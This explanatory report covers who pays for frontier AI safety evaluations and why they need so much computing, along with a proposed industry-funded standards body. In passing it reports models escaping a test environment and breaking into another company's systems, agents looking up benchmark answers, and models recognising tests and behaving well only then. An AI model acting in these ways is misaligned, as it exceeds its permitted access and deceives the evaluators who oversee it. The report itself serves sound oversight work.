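# Who pays to test frontier AI models for safety, and the computing that testing requires

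## Who tests frontier models, and who pays for it today

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A model that writes good software or explains a laboratory protocol may also help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon. Safety evaluations are structured tests that help assess the risk of such serious harm. Developers run many of these tests themselves. Third-party evaluators are organisations separate from the developer that test its models or check its safety claims.

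An evaluation may measure capability, behaviour or the strength of safeguards. A capability test measures what a model can do when testers try hard to draw the ability out. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes the methods of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). To test hacking skill, the institute hides a piece of text, the "flag", in a target computer system, and the model has to find it using software tools. To assess misuse, it also runs human studies, which compare people who attempt a task with the model's help against people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

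Behavioural tests check whether the model misbehaves without being asked to, for instance by taking actions outside its assignment or giving a false account of its work. In safeguard tests, the tester tries to get past the developer's defences, which include both the model's training to refuse certain requests and the filters around it.

These purposes require different versions of the model. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task, so a capability tester wants a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse. A safeguard tester needs the version that the public will get.

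Even a careful test supports only a modest conclusion. UK AISI judged the science too young for an evaluation to certify a system as safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure people can learn much from test results about settings that weren't tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

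### From access to published result

UK AISI writes, reviews and approves its tasks, its scoring rules and a draft of its report before it gets access to the model, because an approaching launch leaves little time later. The developer then provides access, usually through an API (application programming interface), which customers' software also uses to send text to a model and get text back. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that most outside tests of frontier models have had no deeper access than this.

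The developer also strongly influences how long testers have access. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days of access to GPT-6 Astra before its public release in 2026. It narrowed its assessment to fit, but received only four business days. SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing group, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

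Once testers have access to a model, they try to get it to show its full ability, which is called elicitation. This can mean rewording the prompts, adding tools, allowing retries, letting the model run for longer or training it further. A low score after weak elicitation may only mean that the tester missed abilities that a more patient malicious user might find. Tuning the prompts on the same tasks that produce the final score makes that score too high, so UK AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

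Scoring is simple when the model either finds the flag or does not. UK AISI has a second language model grade open-ended answers against a rubric that specialists wrote, and it calibrates those grades against human ones. Its 2024 plan had three levels of effort: automated tests that take a few days, a standard round of one to two weeks with some manual work, and several weeks of full expert probing and human studies. SecureBio's four days would be enough only for the lightest of these.

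Test results go to the developer first. They may then appear in the system card, which the developer publishes with a new model, and sometimes in a report by the tester. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends that published results include the method, the exact configuration of the model, and the finding's uncertainty and limits, but leave out details that would help an attacker.

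Practice often falls short of this, partly because developers control the published text. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared the companies' terms for outside testing. Outside testers of OpenAI's unreleased models worked under confidentiality agreements and needed approval to publish that work, and OpenAI had the final say on what went into the system card. At Google DeepMind, internal experts took the outside testers' raw data and analyses, rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports themselves.

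### The kinds of tester

Developers' own staff test frontier models first and do most of the testing. In the industry's account, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), internal teams assess what a model can do and then whether the mitigations are good enough, and third parties may confirm or supplement either stage. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes how one developer tested a model's hacking skill on capture-the-flag challenges at undergraduate, graduate and professional level, plus eight challenges matched to particular skills such as reconnaissance. The model crossed the developer's early-warning threshold but stayed below its danger level. Internal testers have the advantage of knowing the model, but their employer profits from its release.

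Some outside testers are paid contractors. Google DeepMind pays its external testers for their time and does not name them. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators will work inside Anthropic with access like that of employees.

Small non-profits do much of the best-known outside testing. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies how far models can work on their own, has roughly 21 to 50 staff, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The paper estimates that specialised non-profits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people full time on frontier AI.

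Government institutes can use secret knowledge of national-security threats when they test models. UK AISI is the large one, with more than 100 technical staff. The US Commerce Department has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called CAISSI in reports from November 2026. Ten members, including the European Union, Japan and Kenya, share methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

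Since March 2026, some outside testers have worked inside the companies. One METR employee spent three weeks probing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI, after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Charnock and colleagues call these "embedded assessments" and want them to run continuously, which would require someone to fund them on an ongoing basis.

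### How money and computing reach them

The main costs of testing are salaries and computing. The computing that a trained model uses when it runs, as opposed to the computing used to train it, is called inference compute. Developers meter and price the use of their models in tokens, the fragments of text, often shorter than a word, that models read and write. If a test has 100 tasks, the tester runs each ten times to get a reliable success rate, and every run takes a million tokens, then testing one model takes a billion tokens.

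Help with this bill often comes as in-kind support, meaning credits, hardware or staff time instead of money. Money and computing can reach a tester through six channels:

- *The developer's own budget.* This pays for the internal teams, and the developer decides how much of its staff time and computing to spend on safety tests.
- *A contract with the developer.* The company buys an evaluation as it would buy any professional service. Some non-profits sell work too: the research group Epoch AI charges industry partners at least what consultants charge and promises to disclose the sponsorship, as Epoch AI's *Support us* explains.
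- *Free API credits.* The developer gives the tester an allowance for using its models. METR takes no payment from AI companies but does get access to their products without paying for all the computing. An allowance can come with a ceiling, too. Google DeepMind and xAI gave outside testers higher quotas than ordinary customers had, the Future of Life Institute found, but still capped the rate of requests or the number of tokens.
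- *A pooled industry fund.* Several developers pay into one pot, and the pot pays the testers. For frontier models this is still mostly a proposal. In July 2025 Tech Policy Press published *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, which called on the companies to set up a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing in the founding members and the first capital.
- *Taxes.* These support the government institutes. Brundage and colleagues give UK AISI's annual funding as £66 million and describe its American counterpart as having substantially fewer resources.
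- *Donations.* Foundations and individuals support many of the non-profits, usually through grants. Founders Pledge, which directs the giving of entrepreneurs, lists $200,000 for Apart Research to run six months of tests on manipulation for the EU's AI Office.

One organization can write a test and another run it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* distinguishes four ways of getting tests written: by governments, by governments with contractors, by third parties on grants, and by the AI companies. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy paid for part of a government test by funding sets of questions that the British and American institutes used on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

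Grants tend to pay for projects, a weakness that matters more as computing bills grow. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) looked at evaluation work in Africa and found good individual studies, but no documented case that combined dedicated computing, a permanent team and a mandate of several years. Kenya's government institute had the team and the mandate, but there was no public record of it having dedicated computing.

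### The ICML mapping study

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), gives the fullest count of who does the testing. For every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models, the researchers identified the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations they mapped, 68%, or roughly 350, came from the developers themselves. The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and in some cases a developer helps fund an evaluator that tests its models.

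The researchers also found that the outside evaluators drew their money from the same small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. This funding was significantly more concentrated than chance allocation would produce. A tester that loses a funder therefore has few others to turn to, and one large funder's change of mind could affect several testers at once.

The map includes only what evaluators and funders disclose. Developers write the system cards, so the count misses any test they leave out. No one can trace an unnamed tester to its funders, which matters for a company like Google DeepMind. The true internal share could be above or below 68%, because counting unpublished internal tests would raise it and counting unmentioned outside tests would lower it. The number of evaluations is also a poor measure of effort, because a short set of questions and a study lasting several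 weeks may each count once.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, from the same conference, compared 186 developer release reports with 248 third-party sources and found that outsiders covered bias and harmful content more broadly and more rigorously than developers did. Outsiders can study these subjects more easily with a public product, but tests for dangerous capabilities often require an unreleased model or one without its safeguards, which outsiders can use only with the developer's consent.

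### Why the payer matters

A tester's duty is to report what the test found, including results that would delay a launch. A developer that pays for the test has a lot of money at stake in that launch. When the developer also chooses the tester, the arrangement is what people in finance call issuer-pays, a term from credit rating, where banks pay the agencies that rate their securities. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a company which can shop around gives every evaluator a reason to be lenient, since leniency wins repeat business. An evaluator can be lenient without lying, by narrowing the test's scope or softening the summary, and Brundage and colleagues note that the bias may be unconscious.

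Refusing a fee removes only part of an evaluator's conflict of interest. An unpaid evaluator still needs the developer's permission to test the next model, and METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Other ties have little to do with test fees: Accenture has a separate business arrangement with Anthropic to promote the use of its products, METR shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and Epoch AI holds AI and semiconductor stocks. Governments and donors have interests too. A government may want its own AI industry to grow, and a donor may already hold firm views about how dangerous the technology is. These disclosures establish a motive, but they don't show that anyone acted on it.

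The evaluators have tried to limit the problem with rules. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) says the Forum's minimum conditions cover access to models, pay that depends on the outcome, and recusal. These rules do not specify who should pay. In a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, the largest American AI companies agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. CNBC reported in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that the accord did not settle how those outsiders would be funded.

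There are five main views on who should test frontier models and who should pay. The first is that the industry should finance a single standards body, a self-regulatory organisation like the one that supervises American stockbrokers, with power to set and enforce rules for its members. The second is that each company should hire its own verifier from among bodies certified by a government. California created such a certificate in September 2026 with SB 813, which calls these bodies independent verification organisations and does not require developers to use one. Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay a compulsory levy into a common fund, and that a separate administrator assign and pay the evaluators. Supporters of public testing want governments to do the work or pay for it, as they do for other matters of national security. The fifth view is that testers should take no money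 from the companies they test. They would then have to live on donations, and either find computing some other way or accept it free from those companies.

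## Why a safety test uses so much computing

Developers charge for their models by the token, so the computing bill for a test is a multiplication:

cost = tasks × repeats × configurations × tokens per run × price per token

A run is one attempt by the model at one task. A configuration is one version of the model with one set of tools and instructions. For example, a hacking test might have 100 tasks, each run ten times in each of four configurations: the helpful-only model and the public model, each with a simple and an elaborate set of tools. That makes 4,000 runs. At 10 million tokens per run and $5 per million tokens, the test uses 40 billion tokens and costs $200,000.

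The price is the least certain number in this example. Developers charge more for text the model writes than for text it reads, and they give a large discount on text it has recently read before. Prices also vary widely between models. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists Claude Opus 4.1 at $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, against $0.10 and $0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The project behind that paper averaged about $16 per million tokens. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports much lower costs: runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. The discount on rereading probably explains much of the gap, because a model working on a long task rereads its own history at every step. At those costs, the 4,000 runs would come to about $40,000 at the average cost per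 run, or almost $240,000 if every run cost as much as the most expensive one.

### What pushes the numbers up

The length of the tasks matters most. Testers increasingly study agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using software tools. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* identified the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. That number rose almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. A task that takes a person a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour's task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. Individual tasks vary widely around this trend, which may not hold outside software and hacking. If it does, better models make testing more expensive, because testers have to give them longer tasks to find the limits of their ability.

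MirrorCode, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a common way of scoring) from Epoch AI, is already at the far end of this scale. The model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. For its leaderboard, Epoch AI runs 30 of these tasks three times each, with up to 10 billion tokens per attempt. If every attempt used its full allowance, one model would use 900 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the illustrative test. Few attempts need that much, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) mentions a single run that cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. Even if SecureBio could pay for such a run, it would not fit into the four business days that SecureBio had with GPT-6 Astra.

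Elicitation increases the computing a test needs in two ways, by lengthening the runs and by multiplying the configurations. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a UK AISI study, used three simple methods. It raised the token limits, let the model replace its older history with a summary when that history grew too long, and allowed up to 999 answers per attempt. Six models each made ten attempts at each of 398 tasks, half of them with feedback after each answer on whether it was right. That came to nearly 24,000 runs, even though the researchers deliberately left out benchmark-specific tools and instructions.

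A tester who wants the model's best performance also has to try different agent set-ups, because the tester can't know beforehand which one will bring out the most ability. The set-ups vary a lot in cost. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a comparison in which the most expensive one cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks.

Safeguards double the number of configurations to test, because the helpful-only model and the public model need separate runs.

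The model may also change after the test. Developers save successive versions, called checkpoints, during training, and testers often get one before the final version exists. This happened when UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so, but failed to complete a second exercise, "Cooling Tower". Anthropic then supplied a newer checkpoint, and the institute had to pay to run both exercises again. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

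The formula also leaves out the computing used to read transcripts. Every run produces a transcript of what the model wrote and did, and nobody can read thousands of them by hand, so testers have other models do it. When Kapoor and colleagues did this for four of their nine benchmarks, they found agents that had looked up the benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task, and agents that had booked flights with the wrong credit card. They also discovered that one of their set-ups had leaked data to the agent, and had to throw out the results of those runs, which had already cost a significant sum. Without the transcript reading, the false scores would have stayed in. Published token counts don't always include this work. McFadyen and colleagues, for instance, exclude the tokens of the models that judged answers.

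### Repeats and rare failures

Models generate text partly at random, and small differences add up over a long task. Ten attempts at the same exercise can therefore produce ten different results, so a handful of attempts gives only a rough estimate of the model's success rate.

Three completions in ten attempts is an observed rate of 30%, with an exact binomial 95% interval from about 7% to 65%. At a true rate of 7%, three or more successes in ten would happen only about 2.5% of the time, and at a true rate of 65%, three or fewer would be about as unlikely. The newer checkpoint's six completions give an interval from about 26% to 88%, so the two intervals overlap. If the checkpoints were equally good, a gap of three or more completions would still occur in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. The completion counts alone are therefore weak evidence that the newer checkpoint had improved,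 but its success on Cooling Tower separately supports that conclusion.

More runs narrow the interval, but halving its width takes four times as many. Estimating a rate of 30% to within ten percentage points either way takes about 80 runs, and to within five points about 320. UK AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, so ten attempts can use a billion tokens and 320 could use 32 billion. Those 32 billion tokens would take up most of the illustrative test's budget while covering only one exercise and one version of the model.

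Luck affects a suite of 100 tasks less, since it averages out across the tasks. But the average is little use to a tester who wants to know whether a model can do one particular dangerous thing. If the model succeeds one time in ten, there is a 59% chance that five attempts will all fail, and a 35% chance that ten will.

Showing that a model almost never does something is harder still. If a model sabotages its work at a rate of p, the chance that all n runs are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean runs, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A hundred clean runs give a bound of about 3%. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 clean runs. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 47,000 runs to support the same claim.

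A limit of one failure in 10,000 tasks is not especially strict, because a model that handled a million tasks a day would still fail 100 times a day at that rate.

The cost of 30,000 runs depends on their length. Short exchanges of 5,000 tokens each, at $5 per million tokens, would cost $750 in total. At $50 per run, as in the illustrative hacking test, the total would be $1.5 million for one configuration. Testers can therefore look for rare failures fairly cheaply in conversation, but not in long pieces of independent work, where an agent has the most opportunity to cause harm.

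The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that models are learning to recognise when someone is evaluating them. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test will do so in every run, however many the tester pays for.

### How the budget changes the finding

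Testers limit the tokens in a run to control costs and treat all models alike. For hacking tasks this used to do little harm, because older models got stuck early and rarely used a larger allowance. But UK AISI and the security company Irregular found that the models of November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. These models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

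Success rates in that study rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled, so each further gain required more computing than the last. Going from 20 to 40 million tokens yields roughly the same gain as going from 10 to 20 million, but takes twice as many additional tokens.

Raising the token limit can change a model's measured skill enough to alter a judgment about risk. UK AISI often expresses hacking skill as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, AISI puts this at roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and roughly 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because AISI gave 12 hours as the length of the longest task in its suite. Among models from the past year, the upward trend in time horizons is also about 60% steeper at the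 higher limit.

UK AISI has nevertheless kept the 2.5-million limit for its long-running comparison of models. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that the suite can no longer measure their horizon. The low limit is sensible for following a trend, but anyone who took the results as the most a model can do would badly underestimate the danger.

Larger budgets don't help in every case. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that published tests commonly use with much larger ones. Where published budgets vary, the table gives the top of the range.

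| Benchmark | Common limit per run | Extended limit | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
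| HealthBench (clinical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the top two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 tasks. On the two software benchmarks, the common limits were already high, which left less to gain, though AISI still found a gain of about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. HealthBench is the real exception. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running its code, and little where it gets no feedback.

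That is plausible, but a tester still can't skip the long runs. The models worked without tools on both Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, yet they gained about 8 points on Humanity's Last Exam even without being told which answers were right. A tester with a new set of biology questions would have to pay for some long runs to find out whether the set resembles Humanity's Last Exam or HealthBench.

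Testing also does not always have a natural stopping point. METR (2026) notes that a score at a high level of spending is not well defined if performance never levels off. METR discusses the alternative of choosing a target score and reporting the least spending that reaches it. For a dangerous ability, this would show how much an attacker would have to pay, but it gives a finite number only if the model can reach the target score.

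A mathematics benchmark with published costs shows how a spending limit affects a result. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 that nobody had solved by August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models each got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

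Epoch AI then let GPT-6 Astra try again with larger budgets and altered tools. Across all attempts, at a cost of over $220,000, it solved five. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper behind the benchmark, give the details:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
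| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the solutions to the last three problems cost more than the $300 limit. The model also had more tries and different tools, so the rise from two to five solved problems can't be attributed to the budget alone. Even with the extra spending, the model failed to solve 56 other problems, most of the set, in 172 attempts.

A pricing error made the limit's influence unusually easy to see. OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software applied those of an older model, which were about half as high. Attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had really spent $545 to $572. In one of them the model disproved problem 1 at a true cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it, as their rules required, but with a limit of $500 the score would have been 3 of 68. (The paper gives the cost of the benchmark run as roughly $20,000.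 This looks like 68 times the nominal $300, because 65 failures at $545 or more come to over $35,000.)

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions from various sources by 29 October 2026, many of them from a batch of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. OpenAI had used a different model, so this doesn't measure what GPT-6 Astra could have done with more money, but it shows how little the September score indicated about which problems AI systems were about to solve.

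### What testers have paid, and where costs are heading

Kapoor and colleagues' Holistic Agent Leaderboard has the most fully documented testing costs. It covered nine models and nine benchmarks in programming, web use, science and customer service, and its 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) later put the total at about $46,000, after the project added more runs, and found that testing one agent on eight of the benchmarks cost a median of about $800.

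A university group could afford these sums. But the runs were short, averaging a little over 100,000 tokens, about a hundredth of the length in the illustrative test, and the project did not cover hacking. Newer figures are higher. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that a single pass through one software benchmark, SWE-bench Multimodal, cost over $1,000 for two of three frontier models and over $2,200 for the most expensive. A pass is one attempt at each task in one configuration, so ten repeats in each of four configurations would take 40 passes and cost about $88,000 for the most expensive model.

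The best evidence on the cost trend comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which combined Epoch AI's records of the tokens each model used on three benchmarks, in science, mathematics and software, with archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025. The cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, while the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year.

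Prices can fall while the cost of the best result rises, because the best models use so much more computing. If prices fall tenfold but a slightly better result takes a hundred times as much computing, the best result costs ten times as much. Someone repeating last year's test at last year's level of performance will pay less each year, but safety testers usually test the newest model, so they face the rising costs. If the illustrative test followed that trend, it would cost between $600,000 and $3.6 million a year later.

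I would not plan a budget on that range, and neither should a funder, without knowing how little data it rests on.

The trend is based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, and none of the three benchmarks measures dangerous abilities. On SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark, the average cost across all models stayed roughly flat, and there is too little data to establish even that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance fell.

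The philosopher Toby Ord had argued that current training methods improve models mainly by making them use more computing at every run. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of any given ability falls fast. That is reassuring for product developers, but it also means that an attack that costs thousands of dollars today may cost hundreds next year, when far more people can afford it. Testers who want to warn of such an attack in advance have to pay today's higher price to test for it.

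### Cheaper tests and what they miss

The simplest way to reduce the computing a test needs is to use fewer tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* studies how to use earlier agents' results to choose a small sample of tasks that still predicts the full score. For seven of its eight benchmarks, it had results from only 13 to 38 agents, built on just two kinds of set-up per benchmark, which limits confidence in the chosen sample. In safety testing, a sample that ranks ordinary agents well may also leave out the few hard tasks that only a dangerous model would solve. Scores from a sample are also hard to compare with other people's. McFadyen and colleagues used at most 100 tasks per benchmark and warn against comparing their scores with published ones.

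Another approach is to stop a run once its outcome seems clear. *EarlyEval* predicts from the steps so far whether the agent will succeed, and ends the run when the prediction is confident enough. *EarlyEval* tested this on three benchmarks, each time predicting the results of an agent left out of the training data. The method saved a substantial share of the steps and tokens and largely preserved the agents' success rates and ranking. But a new model may recover from positions in which every earlier agent failed, and late successes distinguished the newest models in UK AISI's hacking tests. Stopping early also hides anything the model would have done later, so the method is a poor fit for behavioural tests.

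Irregular proposes finding the most economical budget by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes, at several token limits. A very low limit produces hardly any successes, so each one is expensive, while a very high limit makes the tester pay for runs that have already gone irretrievably wrong. AISI suggests choosing the limit in between, where a success costs least. This gives a fair estimate of what an attack would cost a criminal trying to save money. But a government trying to break into one particular network might be willing to pay ten times as much, and the method would miss what it could achieve.

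Forecasting could save the most computing, but it has the least evidence behind it. UK AISI is developing ways to predict performance at high token budgets from runs with smaller budgets, by extending the curve of success against tokens. To estimate how often a rare failure would occur, a tester could measure how close each of a few thousand runs came to failing and extrapolate from the closest ones. Both methods assume that the pattern continues beyond the data, so the first would miss an ability that appears suddenly at 60 million tokens, and the second would miss a new kind of failure.

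Testers can also use cheap tests to decide when to run expensive ones. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy sought proposals for research on when a cheap test's result should trigger an expensive test. This approach works only if the cheap test reliably picks up the warning signs, so someone still has to run both tests, including the expensive one in full, on enough models to establish the link.

### Costs that are not computing

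Much of the expense of a test comes before the model runs. To translate a model's results into human working time, someone has to pay skilled people to do the same tasks. UK AISI has timed experts on just over a third of its hacking tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. It has only a few timings for its six longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

Experts also write the tasks and grade any answers a computer can't check. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a mathematics project, First Proof, in which 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions from AI systems, with two or three on each. The organisers would have to repeat that work for every new system. Setting up the tests also takes engineers' time. Before Kapoor and colleagues built their common software, a single benchmark could take one person a week to set up.

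Some test materials are expensive to buy. A client asked EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI models, for a harder version of a well-known hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious flaws that nobody had published. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, told Axios that to build it responsibly he would have to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. He would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million, several times as much as the computing in the illustrative test.

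## The case for one standards body funded by the industry

The best-known plan for industry-funded testing comes from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, a company that would help pay for it. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026) calls on the United States to create a standards body that would test frontier models before release. He wants the body to resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that American brokerage firms fund and that regulates them under government supervision.

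The body would first have to decide which models count as frontier models. It would choose benchmarks, set thresholds on them, and update both as models improve. A developer whose model met the thresholds would become a "Frontier Lab", regardless of its country or whether it let others download the model. Models that fell short, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

Frontier AI developers would then share each new model up to 30 days before release. The body would test for hacking skill, biological threats and other serious dangers, and check whether agents try to get around their guardrails or show signs of deception. It would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories where national security is at stake. It would revise the tests perhaps every quarter and drop those that no longer distinguish between models. Developers would advise on the tests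 at first, but the body would later write its own and keep them from developers, who could otherwise train models to answer the questions.

Taking part would be voluntary at first. Once the tests were shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide whether the tests worked, or what would count as a pass. He suggests that the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs if things became serious enough. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, treated this power as one of the plan's main features.

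A full 30 days would be a large improvement on what outside testers usually get. It contains 20 to 22 business days, which is roughly the minimum that an independent evaluation often needs, according to the AEF-1 standard. SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra. But "up to 30 days" sets only a maximum, so a developer could offer one week and still comply.

### Why the money would come from industry

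Hassabis says the body would need substantial funds, probably mostly from industry, to attract first-rate technical staff and provide the computing for large-scale tests.

The illustrative hacking test uses $200,000 of computing. Suppose six developers each release four frontier models a year, and the body runs 20 tests of that size on each model. Those 480 tests would cost $96 million a year in computing alone. By comparison, UK AISI's entire annual funding is £66 million. The developers could probably provide the computing for less, since the price they charge customers normally exceeds the cost of running the model.

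This shows that the body would need a lot of money, but not that AI companies have to provide it, because a government could raise the same amount through taxes. Hassabis's argument therefore also has to assume that governments won't spend that much or can't pay salaries competitive with the companies'. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) gives this some support, reporting that industry insiders doubt whether CAISI has the expertise and funding to examine frontier models properly. But those insiders may prefer a tester of their own, so I give their opinion limited weight.

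The argument for having a single body is stronger, whoever pays for it. With only one evaluator, a company can't shop around for a lenient one. A single body could also use the same tasks and token limits for every developer. A model's measured skill can depend heavily on the token limit, so two testers using different limits could disagree badly about it.

The drawback is that a mistake in the common tests would affect every model at once, and there might be no other tester to notice it. Hassabis proposes that the body encourage outside auditors to help with assessments and develop new tests. This would reduce the problem if those auditors had their own access to the models.

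### From a federal plan to the companies' own authority

The companies had a practical reason to want a predictable reviewer. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that both companies called the government's moves excessive.

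Hassabis spent months briefing officials and rival companies before he published his essay. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea within about a day. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed with the direction but preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body working before the end of the year.

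The same week, Eastland and Cook reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. An independent AI regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees financial markets and supervises FINRA. Wall Street, which worried about AI-assisted hacking, would have a larger part in setting safety standards, as would the AI companies. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but the president had not yet seen it.

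The federal plan then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of reporting by the news site The Information, attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House reportedly then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything further.

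OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a body without government oversight, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which the companies hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. These details come from unnamed people familiar with the plan.

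李 lists four planned tasks for SAFA:

- supporting tests by third parties before a model's release
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how the companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made
- certifying independent auditors

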